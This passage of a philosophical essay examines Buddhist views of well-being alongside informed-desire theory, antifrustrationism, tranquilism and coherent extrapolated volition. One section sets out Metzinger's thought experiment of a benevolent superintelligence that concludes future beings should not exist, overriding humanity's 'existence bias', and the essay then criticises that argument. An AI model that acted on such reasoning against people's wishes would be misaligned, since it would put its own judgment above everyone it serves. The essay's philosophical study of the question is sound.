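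Bodies decay, but living bodies are also warm, and people enjoy embracing them. A fair test would expose the meditator to both facts equally vividly and often. If worldly desires still faded, that would be good evidence that they depended on not looking closely.

Even a fair version of the test might prove less than Brandt hoped. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper objects that techniques of this kind could remove almost any desire. Brandt replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that the process would actually weaken it. Piper answers that what "would actually" happen is still hypothetical, so Brandt has not drawn a real distinction. That doesn't seem to follow, because a hypothetical claim can still be true, just as it can be true that salt would dissolve in water even if nobody puts it there.

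Piper makes the stronger point, in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, that Brandt confuses conditioning with rational reflection. At most, his procedure separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. If a nurse pictured ungrateful patients every morning, she might stop wanting to help them, but nobody would conclude that her wish to help had been irrational. A Buddhist may accept judging desires by their health, since the Buddha compares himself to a doctor. But then a standard of health, not the patient's preferences, determines which desires count.

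The success of a treatment also doesn't show that it uncovered something already there. *Know Thyself?* accepts that cognitive behavioural therapy works, but argues that it appears to impose coherence on patients' states of mind instead of finding the core beliefs it is supposed to identify. Similarly, meditation might make people calmer and kinder without showing that they had really wanted to be that way all along.

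If meditation produces new desires, it may look like a way of making people content with little. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The fox's preference changes through a process he neither chooses nor notices. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately try to change what they want, and gives Buddhists and Stoics as examples. He adds that people who adapt like the fox usually think less of what they cannot have, while character planners aim to think more highly of what they can have.

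Buddhists do well on the first of these tests. Bhaddiya, the former king, gave up riches he already had, so he was not consoling himself for failing to get them. The second test is harder for them, because a teacher who compares pleasure to a meatless bone is teaching students to think less of it. And when parents send a child to a monastery, other people plan his character for him.

Buddhist training is better described as character planning than as the discovery of hidden preferences. An adult who takes it up has decided, perhaps for good reasons, to become someone with different wants. Her decision gives those later wants some authority over her life. Tom has made no such decision, so nobody can say that he already wants, deep down, what years of meditation would lead him to want.

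### Can the informed self speak for Tom?

Even without Buddhist training, a fully informed person would be very different from an ordinary one. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this makes the whole approach unworkable. A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, crazy88, and a co-author explain four of his objections in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*:

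- **Too many voices.** What the informed self wants would change over time, and nothing determines which stage of it should give the advice.
- **Amnesia.** Some lives can be judged only from the inside, and living one can prevent a person from judging another fairly. The informed self might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from having lived it.
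- **Madness.** The process might drive the informed self insane.
- **Better off dead.** After experiencing so much better lives, the informed self might think the ordinary person's life was not worth living.

The second and fourth objections are especially strong for a Buddhist adviser. Someone who has ended craving may remember what it was like to long for a child, but she can no longer feel that longing. She also regards ordinary experience as pervaded by suffering, so she may rate Tom's life much lower than he does.

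Connie Rosati made two further objections in 1995. The first is that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about, and she may not care what her informed self wants. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, gives the example of someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to.

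Rosati's second objection is that the informed self could not exist. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity, it would have to take on such different characters that it would have no character of its own from which to choose between them.

Norlin points out that these objections are aimed at theories that require people to know everything about their options. A theory that required only what a person can know might avoid them. This helps the Buddhist with the second objection, since Tom can learn how craving works without living every possible life. It helps less with the first, because awakening changes what people care about as well as what they know.

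Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that people's ideals are part of what motivates them, even when those ideals conflict with their other wants. If Maya already wishes she could care about her farm without hating Tom, a less grasping version of her can speak for that wish. But if Tom has no such ideal, the awakened adviser's views are still alien to him.

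The no-self doctrine weakens one form of this complaint. If Tom says that the adviser is not really him, a Buddhist can answer that nothing makes Tom at seventy really him either, apart from psychological connections that come in degrees. The adviser is therefore not disqualified simply because she is a different person. But the doctrine also strengthens the complaint. Without a shared self, only memories, aims and attachments connect Tom to his adviser, and awakening would change his aims and remove many of his attachments. Her claim to speak for Tom therefore becomes weaker the more Buddhist insight changes her.

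A Buddhist might respond that good advice is good no matter who gives it. But then something other than the adviser's wants must make the advice good. Shemmer points out that if we merely ask what the informed self wants for the actual self, the answer may reflect only the informed self's own goals. It might want leisure for itself and hard work for the actual self. We could require the informed self to be benevolent, and a Buddhist would add compassion. But being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

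In one of Shemmer's examples, a person's informed self has a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require, and then wants the actual person to convert too. Shemmer thinks such advice should count only if someone could in principle justify it to the actual person, or at least to somebody she has good reason to trust. An awakened adviser who told Tom to give up the town would have to show him that the facts about craving require this, not merely permit it.

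The philosopher David Enoch, whom gwern quotes in *Against utilitarianism*, asks why anyone who thinks preferences make things good should want to correct them at all. We change the battery in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, whatever the watch showed would be right. Similarly, correcting preferences makes obvious sense if they are evidence of a good that exists independently of them. crazy88 and the co-author defend coherent extrapolated volition, which extends the idea of correcting preferences from one person to humanity, partly by arguing that a method for finding what is valuable only needs to be accurate enough.

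Enoch's question is easier to answer for small corrections. Tom wants the town partly because he wants a dry house near his friends, so when he learns about the floods, he changes his vote because of something he already wants. Buddhist training is meant to change those deeper wants too. A desire theorist could defend that change in the same way only if Harris's psychological claim were true in a very strong form, with Tom already wanting an end to dissatisfaction more than anything else, including his house and his friends.

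## What would a Buddhist put in the place of preference satisfaction?

Correcting people's preferences makes most sense if something other than those preferences makes an outcome good, so a Buddhist who wants to correct them has to say what that is. Harris thinks the classical Indian texts do not settle this, because their writers did not clearly separate what is good in itself from what is good for its results. The texts praise compassion, for example, which could be good because it leads to a mind without suffering, because it helps people get the freedom from suffering that they want, or because being compassionate is itself part of living well. The texts fit all three explanations, and their praise of awakening is similarly ambiguous.

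Christopher Gowans, whose 2016 essay Hidalgo quotes, agrees that Buddhists say much about well-being but offer little philosophy of it. He attributes this to their practical aims. Unlike Harris, who leaves room for an informed-desire theory, Gowans thinks Buddhism is probably inconsistent with desire-satisfaction theories. He finds it compatible with most other theories of well-being, including objective list theories, which hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them.

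Harris argues that the Buddhist account of suffering removes most of what modern philosophers put on such lists, even if we don't settle on a theory. A long friendship, a career that helps others and an evening at the theatre each tie a person to a life in which suffering keeps coming back, even if they don't obviously strengthen craving. By this reasoning, a woman in a miserable but well-paid job is worse off if her salary lets her care for her children and give to charity, because she is then less likely to leave. Only the virtues that lead to liberation, and perhaps freedom from suffering itself, remain on the list.

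Harris concludes that a life devoted to ending craving is best on any of the theories, so Buddhists can leave open why it is best. That may be enough for a monk deciding how to spend his life, but someone choosing between futures needs an answer, because the theories disagree about whether to fill the valley with pleasure, fill it with kindness or leave it empty.

### The argument for pleasure

Hidalgo thinks that one Buddhist tradition is committed to an answer. He does not claim that Abhidharma philosophers were hedonists, only that their view of what exists supports hedonism, the theory that pleasure is the only thing good in itself:

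1. Only *dharmas*, the simple elements that remain after analysis, ultimately exist.
2. Something can be good in itself only if it ultimately exists.
3. So only dharmas can be good in themselves.
4. The only dharmas that could plausibly be good in themselves are pleasant feelings.
5. So only pleasure is good in itself.

Hidalgo defends the second premise by arguing that what makes an everyday statement conventionally true is that accepting it reliably leads to successful practice. "Evil spirits cause disease" is conventionally false because people who believe it spend money on rituals that they could have spent on vaccines. A practice succeeds only if it makes people better off. Explaining conventional truth therefore requires already knowing what makes people better off, so a theory of well-being based on conventional truths would be circular. Hidalgo concludes that a theory of well-being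 must refer only to things that ultimately exist.

The circularity arises only on this pragmatic account of conventional truth, which Hidalgo acknowledges is one of several. If "there is a pot" is true because simple elements are arranged in a certain way, we can check it without a theory of welfare. Friendship could then be real by convention and still be good in itself. Madhyamaka philosophers have a further reason to reject the premise, because they think nothing exists ultimately. By Hidalgo's condition, nothing would then be good in itself, not even freedom from suffering.

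Hidalgo reaches the fourth premise by elimination. The argument excludes friendship and knowledge because they are composite. It also excludes the satisfaction of a desire, which involves a subject, a state of affairs and a relation between them. Among the simple mental elements, attention and perception don't seem good in themselves, and intention is only as good as its goal, but pleasant feeling does seem good in itself. Hidalgo imagines an evildoer who puts a device in someone's brain that blocks all pleasure for life. The victim can still bring up her children, learn and carry out her plans, but nearly everyone would agree that the device is terrible for her.

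Hidalgo admits that this elimination is not conclusive. Abhidharma authors call many mental states wholesome, including compassion, and some of these may be good in themselves. He replies that "wholesome" may mean only "useful". For example, they list fear of wrongdoing as wholesome, yet it seems valuable only because it prevents harm. It is much less obvious that compassion is valuable only for the pleasure it produces or the pain it prevents.

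Hidalgo also has to explain why the Buddha compared sensual pleasures to burning embers. He answers that pleasure is good in itself but usually leads to craving, and so to suffering. Harris calls the prospects of Buddhist hedonism "grim". He points out that the texts seldom mention the pleasures of awakened people and give no sign that such pleasures are the aim of the path.

Hidalgo argues that if wholes are unreal, no combination of things can be worth more than its parts. The value of a life is then the sum of its pleasures and pains, and it makes no difference whether the life improved or declined. But a life is also a whole, so although we can add up the pleasure in the world on Hidalgo's theory, we can't say, as an ultimate truth, that any of it was good for Tom.

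A hedonist seems bound to recommend Nozick's experience machine. Hidalgo accepts that a life inside might contain more pleasure, and argues that the usual reasons for staying out are weak. One is the desire to be a certain sort of person, which he has already rejected because it refers to a lasting self. Another is the desire to be in contact with reality. Hidalgo replies that people outside the machine are also deceived, since they think lasting objects and persons surround them. He adds that people inside could discover the truth through the same introspection and philosophical arguments as people outside.

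But as with Maya's roof, the kind acts that a person imagines in the machine help nobody outside it. A hedonist can object to this because of what the people outside feel. If everyone in the valley had a reliable machine, a hedonist would have no objection left.

### Virtue as part of the good

Other interpreters treat virtue as valuable in itself. Harris reports that Charles Goodman, in *Consequences of Compassion* (2009), attributes to Buddhists an objective list theory on which both virtues and pleasurable states of mind are valuable for their own sake. Damien Keown, in *The Nature of Buddhist Ethics*, holds that awakening consists of virtuous states that are valuable in themselves. On his view, someone who has perfected wisdom and compassion is already awakened, so these virtues are not only a means to awakening.

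Harvey, in *Buddhism and human flourishing*, describes a list from a manual of Buddhist psychology that such theories could draw on. It contains twenty-five wholesome states, including mindfulness, lovingkindness, tranquillity, compassion, wisdom and joy at other people's good fortune. Harris is not convinced that Goodman has ruled out the possibility that Buddhists value such states only as means. That is a fair doubt about what the texts say, but a modern Buddhist can still ask whether it is more plausible that these states are valuable in themselves or only as means.

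Hidalgo's pleasure-blocking device helps show how these views differ. For Hidalgo, the victim has lost everything that could have been good in itself. On Goodman's reading, she has lost one kind of good and kept another. On Keown's, she could still come close to the best possible life, though she presumably couldn't feel joy at other people's good fortune.

A drug that made everyone in the valley blissful and indifferent to one another would have the opposite effect. It would be good under Hidalgo's theory and bad under Keown's. Under Goodman's reading, we can't judge it until someone decides how to weigh kindness against pleasure, a problem much like Harsanyi's of weighing Maya against Tom.

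### Is a satisfied want better than no want?

Hidalgo, Goodman and Keown all think a good future contains something, whether pleasure, virtue or both. But Buddhists often describe their goal as the end of something. If only the end of craving matters, a valley with nobody in it is as good as a valley full of arhats.

A modern argument about preferences leads to a similar result. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) assumes that how good a world is depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied. He argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good, a view he calls antifrustrationism. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

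In his example, someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives a woman named Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. She now has one more satisfied preference, but it is hard to believe that she is better off. Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy preferences by changing either the facts or the preferences so that the two match. If every satisfied preference added value, we could easily improve the world by creating preferences that match the existing facts.

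Fehige's view also protects the preferences people already have. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that would make a happy person abandon her goals, her career and the people she loves, but would increase her well-being over her lifetime. If satisfying new desires adds value, that value could make up for the loss of the old desires she wanted to keep. On Fehige's view, satisfying the new desires adds no value, so it cannot compensate her for that loss.

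The view has serious drawbacks. In the year when Tom wanted twenty things and got sixteen, only the four disappointments count, so he would have been better off wanting nothing. Every actual life contains some frustrated preferences, so on this view every life is worse than no life. Contestabile (2014), in *Negative Preference Utilitarianism*, adds the objection that a perfect life of one year has the same value as a perfect life of a hundred, because neither contains any frustration. Early death can still be harmful because, as the Center for Reducing Suffering notes, it can frustrate a person's preferences. But if we could choose which people to create, we would have no reason to prefer people who would live a perfect century to people who would want, and get, only a perfect year.

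Contestabile reports that Fehige counted the Buddha on his side, but a Buddhist has reason to accept only part of Fehige's argument. Kate's case supports the claim that satisfying a preference is not valuable in itself, which is much of what Buddhists need to argue against desire-satisfaction theory. The further conclusion that every life is worse than none depends on the assumption that only preferences matter. A Buddhist who thinks pleasure or compassion is good in itself rejects that assumption.

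### Tranquilism

In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) draws on Buddhist and Epicurean ideas to develop a theory about the value of experiences. On this theory, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for a person if and only if she has no craving to change it. A craving is a felt need for the present experience to be different, and stronger cravings make a moment worse. Pleasure is useful because it drives out cravings, but once they are gone, more pleasure does not make the moment better.

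In one of Gloor's examples, you are lying half asleep in a comfortable bed at three in the morning. You learn that a minute's walk through the cold would take you to the most intense pleasure you have ever felt. It would last two hours, and you would remember none of it. A hedonist would say you lose something important by staying in bed. Gloor thinks staying is perfectly fine if you are content and do not crave the pleasure.

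Tranquilism also implies a different verdict on Hidalgo's device, since the victim's experience would be flawless if she never craved the missing pleasure. Likewise, people with a condition called pain asymbolia report feeling pain without being bothered by it, and according to Gloor such pain isn't bad. Hidalgo thinks feelings are good or bad because of how they feel, so he would have to count the pain as bad if it still felt unpleasant.

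Gloor concedes that a hedonist could accept this whole account of how cravings work and still value happiness above unconsciousness. Neuroscience alone cannot settle the disagreement, because Gloor and the hedonist may agree about what happens in the mind and differ only about what is valuable.

A person in dreamless sleep has no cravings, and neither does someone who was never born. Gloor therefore thinks tranquilists should rank all forms of non-consciousness among the best states. But tranquilism covers only the value of experiences. People also have goals that they endorse on reflection, and Gloor allows these to outweigh the judgement that an empty world is better. Such goals offer less guidance about creating new people, who have no goals yet. On that question, Gloor finds it plausible that creating happy beings is never valuable in itself.

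Three imaginary futures for the valley show how these theories differ. In the blissful one, the residents feel intense pleasure all day and take no interest in one another. In the virtuous one, they are wise and kind, with milder pleasures and occasional pains they don't mind. In the third, the valley is empty. None contains any cravings or frustrated preferences.

| What matters | Blissful valley | Virtuous valley | Empty valley |
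|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure (Hidalgo) | Best | Second | Last |
| Virtue and pleasure (Goodman) | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | Last |
| Perfected virtue (Keown) | Tied for last | Best | Tied for last |
| No frustrated preferences (Fehige) | Tied | Tied | Tied |
| No craving (Gloor) | Tied | Tied | Tied |

Real residents would have at least a few cravings and frustrated preferences, so the empty valley would rank first by Fehige's standard. It would also rank first by Gloor's, as far as experience is concerned.

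### A benevolent machine

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagined a superintelligence that reaches the same verdict about the whole planet. In the thought experiment, which Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, sets out, the machine understands human minds better than humans do and is better at moral reasoning. It also respects the values that people gave it, including the value of happiness for all sentient beings. It reasons roughly as follows:

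1. Sentient creatures suffer and have their preferences frustrated much more often than they can discover for themselves, and almost none has even a neutral balance over its life.
2. Suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks. People recognize this when they think it more important to help someone who is suffering than to make a contented person happier. Minimizing suffering is therefore an even higher value of theirs than maximizing happiness.
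3. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
4. So it is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth not to exist.

Humans cannot accept this conclusion because of what Metzinger calls existence bias, a tendency to do almost anything to go on existing. He links it to *bhava-taṇhā*, the Buddha's term for craving for existence. In a German version of the essay, Metzinger (2017) includes this Buddhist diagnosis in the machine's own reasoning. The anti-natalism in the title is the view that people should stop having children so that humanity ends peacefully. Its defenders generally do not call for killing anyone. Metzinger stresses that he means the scenario as a way to think through the consequences of people's own moral intuitions, not as a prediction.

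He also says the first premise may be false, or that people could make it false. He describes an alternative, Scenario 2, in which people are freed from their biological burdens by meditation, new drugs or brain technology, perhaps with the machine's help. But he adds that a planet of "vegan Buddhas" would still be full of suffering wild animals. The first premise is as hard to test as the Buddhist claim about subtle suffering.

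The argument has other gaps. Happiness can still have some weight even if suffering takes priority, so a sufficiently happy future might be worth having. People who never exist cannot suffer, but they also have no interests that non-existence could serve, so the machine's argument can show at most that their lives would have been bad.

Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, objects that the thought experiment leaves out people's life goals and that there is no uniquely correct way to teach a machine ethics. If the machine inferred people's values from their choices, it could never conclude that they were biased towards existing, because their choice to go on living would show that they valued living. If it worked from idealized values, the result would depend on how its makers told it to resolve people's inconsistencies. Gloor prefers something like Scenario 2,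 which people with very different values could support.

### The Buddhist replies

The Buddha's first sermon lists craving for non-existence among the causes of suffering, along with craving for sensual pleasure and craving for existence. People who long for the world to end are therefore still craving. This is a good criticism of their state of mind, but it doesn't apply to Metzinger's machine, which has no such longing and which he says would also have no difficulty ending its own existence. Someone can judge that an empty world would be better without craving it, just as the Buddha could choose to teach without craving students.

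The traditional reply is that extinction would not work. If craving leads to rebirth, people who die still craving will be reborn, as other creatures or in other worlds if no humans are left. Buddhists also regard a human life as a rare opportunity to practise the path, so ending human births would remove one of the best chances to escape rebirth. In Contestabile's view, such doctrines explain why Buddhism remains influential while Fehige's kind of ethics strikes most people as absurd. The doctrine of rebirth gives a reason to distrust worldly happiness, and Buddhists see the end of rebirth as entry into a perfect state rather than nothingness.

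This reply shows that extinction is the wrong method, but not how different the goals are. In the early discourses, an arhat who dies is not reborn, so if everyone became an arhat, eventually nobody would be left in the cycle of rebirth. The Buddha rejected the view that leaving the cycle is annihilation, and he declined to say what becomes of an awakened person after death. But Contestabile says that the most consistent discourses describe the end of rebirth negatively, as the complete cessation of the five aggregates, including consciousness.

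Mahāyāna Buddhists can also reply that a bodhisattva accepts more lives in order to free others, and so has a reason to go on living for as long as anyone suffers. But this is not a reason for those others to exist, and the bodhisattva's task would be complete once the last suffering being was freed. Śāntideva goes further in the last chapter of the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, where he wishes all beings an immeasurably long and happy life. That would be an odd wish if no life could be better than not existing.

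Many modern Buddhists doubt or reject rebirth. If there is no rebirth, death ends a person's suffering whether or not she is awakened, and an end to all births would eventually end all suffering. The warning about craving for non-existence would still apply to people who hate the world, and compassion would still give people a reason to live for one another. But neither would show that a world with people in it is better than an empty one.

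To show that, a Buddhist who rejects rebirth needs something that is good in itself. If that good is pleasure, as Hidalgo argues, humanity's future is worth having only if its pleasures outweigh its pains, which Metzinger denies as part of his first premise. If it is virtue, a future of wise and compassionate people has value even if they are sometimes in pain, but someone still has to say how much suffering that value can justify.

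Such a Buddhist could instead follow Gloor and let people's goals outweigh the appeal of an empty world. Most people want humanity to continue. But then whether there should be a future at all would depend on people's preferences, and the Buddhist would have to show that wanting humanity to continue is more than craving for existence.

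## What would coherent extrapolated volition do with the no-self doctrine?

Most people want to go on living, and Buddhists suspect that this wish depends partly on a mistake about the self. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a superintelligence would correct such mistakes for everyone at once when working out what people would want if they were better informed. If the no-self doctrine is true, these better-informed people would know it.

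*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man named Fred who wants a diamond. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this does not help Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

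Most questions need more than one missing fact. Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. Before he could say how a superintelligence should work, he would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky wants the superintelligence to predict such changes for all of humanity. His definition has several parts:

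1. People know more, as Fred would if he could see inside the boxes.
2. They think faster and better. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler method after another week's thought.
3. They are more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man named Steve. He says that Steve is dangerous, but really he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to be free of it one day. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.
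4. They have "grown up farther together", talking to and influencing one another, instead of each developing alone.
5. The superintelligence acts where the resulting wishes converge and support one another.
6. People's wishes about the method count too. They can exclude a desire they do not want counted, and humanity can replace the whole procedure with a different one.

Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong when extrapolating a person's wishes. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wishes are. Muddle is how far they contradict each other, as when someone would not want a banana if he had one but would complain if he had none. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree with it, at a medium distance he would agree after a long education, and at a long distance he could not understand it at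 all.

The 2004 essay also contains a rule that distant volitions may forbid things more easily than they may command them. Suppose people's far-future selves would very probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. He later makes the rule optional, because it might make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct.

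He has since become more cautious about using CEV. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, he calls it far too difficult a goal for the first very advanced AI. He says it might suit a second one, built after the first had completed some limited task that removed the immediate danger.

### One wish, step by step

Suppose Tom wants to live forever as the same self. He wants the inner owner of his present thoughts to be there in a thousand years, not just somebody with his memories.

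The first step is to let Tom know more. If the superintelligence found the Buddhist arguments sound, the extrapolated Tom would learn that he has no such owner. He would not necessarily learn that he does not exist, because the arguments from control and composition mainly support the modest version of the doctrine.

Being told this may not change Tom much. In *So It Goes*, the philosopher J. David Velleman argues that losing the belief in an enduring self would have far more radical effects than Parfit imagined, and that philosophical argument alone cannot produce them. This is consistent with how the Tibetan monastics denied the self but still feared its annihilation. Tom's extrapolated wish may therefore depend on whether "knew more" means informing him or training him.

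Yudkowsky's text allows for more than giving people information. To explain what the superintelligence would estimate, he imagines giving someone new knowledge, having them think for a year, and seeing what their opinions would be after fifty years of growing up. In the Arbital version, people would also know themselves perfectly. A Buddhist could say that people don't know themselves perfectly until they have seen directly, through meditation, that nothing in them is a self. But years of meditation probably also give people new desires, in which case this reading would put much more than knowledge into the first step.

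Next, Tom thinks faster and works out what the doctrine implies for his plans. He may run into a problem described in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024). Transhumanists hope that technology will free people from human limitations and make them posthuman. According to the paper, the usual reason for wanting to become posthuman makes sense only if identity is the further fact Parfit denied, but the usual reason for thinking it possible makes sense only if Parfit was right. If the same is true of living for a thousand years, the view on which Tom could do it also takes away his reason for wanting to.

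Becoming more the person he wishes he were could push Tom either way. He may wish he were less afraid of death, or he may admire people who never give up. Growing up further with Maya, Ruth and several million Buddhists would expose him to arguments on both sides. He would still have to decide what to do with a wish about a self that never existed.

### Values about things that do not exist

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes the same problem in machines. An agent's goals refer to things in its ontology, which is its model of what the world contains. If the agent adopts a better model, its goals may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For example, a machine may aim to keep a space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it then learns quantum physics, in which atoms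 are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious what it should aim for.

De Blanc's solution is to translate the new model back into the old one. For each state s in the new model, the agent works out how likely it is to correspond to each state t in the old model. It then values s by what it used to think of those old states:

new value of s = Σ (probability that s corresponds to t) × (old value of t)

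To find the probabilities, a program searches for the translation that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. De Blanc tested this on a robot that believes it is in a four-square corridor and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

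| New square | Corresponding old square | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about ½ each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The robot's goal is still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been the third of the four old squares, the new fourth square would be worth 1 and the new third square about ½.

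Colthurst (2013) objects that an agent seldom needs to search for the translation, because the evidence for a new theory usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Colthurst's main objection, though, is that the translated goal may be well defined without being what the robot really wants.

Both objections apply to Tom. Buddhists say that "Tom" is a convenient name for a connected series of bodily and mental events, so "Tom will be alive tomorrow" is easy to translate. People who believe in a self expect to see the same things tomorrow as people who do not. If a new inner owner took over Tom's body and memories every night, nobody would notice, including Tom. A method that matches models by their predictions therefore cannot find anything in the Buddhist model that corresponds to the owner in "The same inner owner will be there tomorrow." It can preserve Tom's wish to be alive, but he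 may say that this was not what he wanted.

Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, applies the idea to people. Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around a house. A prankster replaces its everyday model of the world with particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goals refer to coins and the new model contains only particles. Dai suggests that people's everyday models divide the world into self, other people and "dumb matter". A person can be selfish just by treating whatever is labelled "self" differently from everything else, but physics contains no such label.

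People keep functioning when they learn physics because they keep the everyday model and use the new theory only where it helps. Buddhists recommend something similar when they keep talking about persons for everyday purposes. Dai doubts that this approach will keep working if people can have vast numbers of copies or merge into group minds. Dai also takes seriously the possibility that the everyday model has no principled translation into the new theory, because evolution put that model together haphazardly.

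### Three things that could happen to the wish

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then discover that heat is only the motion of particles. They could decide that there is no such thing as heat and stop caring about it, or despair at living in a universe without it. He advises them to conclude that heat was always moving particles, and to go on valuing it. Tom has similar options.

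Tom may lose his wish and no longer care whether anyone in a thousand years is him. Something like this may have happened to Holden Karnofsky, who holds a view of identity based on Parfit's. In the Cold Takes post *What counts as death*, he writes that he probably doesn't fear death as most people do, because he has already changed enough to have come most of the way to death a few times. We can't tell from one report whether the view reduced his fear or whether he found it easy to accept because he was already less afraid. If Tom lost his wish, the superintelligence would need other reasons to keep him alive. He might have many, such as wanting to see his grandchildren grow up.

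Alternatively, the wish may transfer to the psychological connections that Parfit thought mattered. Yudkowsky seems to expect wishes to survive in this way. In his story, Fred hopes to lose his hatred by becoming "a celestial being of pure energy", and his hope of losing it grows stronger even after he learns that such beings are a myth.

Transferring the wish leaves Tom with another choice. Suppose half of his memories, habits and aims change every fifty years. About one in a thousand of his present ones would remain after 500 years, and about one in a million after 1,000 years. Yet each year's Tom would be almost exactly like the previous year's. If he wants an unbroken chain from each year's Tom to the next, he can have it for as long as the superintelligence can keep him alive. If he wants direct connections to the person he is now, living longer gives him less and less of what he wants,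 unless the superintelligence stops him from changing, which a Buddhist would regard as clinging.

The wish may also persist unchanged. Tom accepts that he has no inner owner and still longs for that owner to survive, which may be roughly the monastics' position. Nothing can satisfy him, because he will object that he is dying if the superintelligence doesn't preserve his memories and plans, and that the survivor isn't really him if it does. In Yudkowsky's terms, his volition is muddled, so it would count for less.

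Tom would be consistent either way. Arbital similarly argues that a person who has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as one who values it as moving particles. Yudkowsky relies on the intuition that ending up valuing nothing would not be sensible. His default rule is that when a thing turns out to consist of certain parts, people should feel about the parts as they felt about the thing.

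Applied to the self, this rule is almost the opposite of the Buddha's advice to stop regarding the aggregates as "mine". Someone who transfers all his attachment from an imaginary owner to a stream of aggregates still has the craving, even though he has corrected his theory of the self.

Yudkowsky has another rule that suits Buddhists better. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had come to value the fluid. When they learned the truth, they should go back to the liking for warmth they had before they adopted the theory, rather than look for the nearest thing to caloric. If belief in a self is a theory too, Tom could go back to the pleasant feelings that came before that belief, without the craving. But Yudkowsky thinks people can't go back beyond a response they were born with. The Tibetan philosophers who think long meditation can remove the innate sense of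 self would disagree. Whether they are right is partly a question for psychology, and a superintelligence would need the answer before it could extrapolate Tom.

### From Tom to everyone

Even if nearly everyone accepted the no-self doctrine after extrapolation, they could still want different things. Some might lose the wish to survive, while others might transfer it to their memories and plans. Suppose that, of a hundred people who accept the doctrine, sixty no longer mind whether they survive and forty strongly want their memories and plans to continue. In Yudkowsky's account, agreement becomes stronger as more people actively want something and weaker as more people actively oppose it. The sixty are indifferent and would not oppose the forty, so the forty would probably get their longer lives.

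Universal agreement that there is no self would not by itself end the pursuit of immortality. People would also have to oppose it, perhaps because they thought endless lives would prolong craving. Even then, mild opposition might not be enough. Yudkowsky says a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might balance a weak, muddled one among 60%.

People might instead stay divided. Buddhists are a minority of the world's population, and most people in many cultures seem to believe in a lasting self. These numbers matter less for CEV than for an ordinary vote, because CEV is based on what people would think after learning more. But Buddhists have not come to agree on the doctrine even after long study. Fletcher (2024) quotes the philosopher Jonardon Ganeri as saying that Buddhist schools and thinkers have interpreted it in widely varying ways.

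Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect less division than we see now. Many disagreements come from factual mistakes or poor reasoning. The wishes of hostile groups also tend to cancel out because they want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. A Buddhist should find this encouraging, because people can share a wish for everyone to be free of suffering without agreeing about the self.

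Where people still disagree, a superintelligence following CEV should do nothing. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want protection from a machine that turns people into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The superintelligence should stop the machine and not interfere with the toppings. Similarly, it could prevent deaths that nobody wants and let each person decide how long to live. This does not work for questions that need one answer for everybody, such as whether the law should treat deleting a copy of Tom as a killing.

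In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai suggests that people will need a breakthrough in understanding how to think about values, one convincing enough for everyone to accept. Dai adds that morality is in large part a status game, which people are reluctant to admit. The dispute over the self shows why agreement on method matters. Many Buddhists regard trained introspection as the best evidence, while their critics suspect that the training produces what it seems to reveal. More information may not lead them to agree while they disagree about what counts as evidence.

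The conclusion might also be one that people cannot yet understand. Anyone can follow the comparison with a chariot in a few minutes, so belief in no-self may be only a short or medium distance away, but a life without attachment to oneself may be a long distance away for Tom. Everyone's distant selves might agree that personal survival does not matter and be unable to explain why to anyone alive today.

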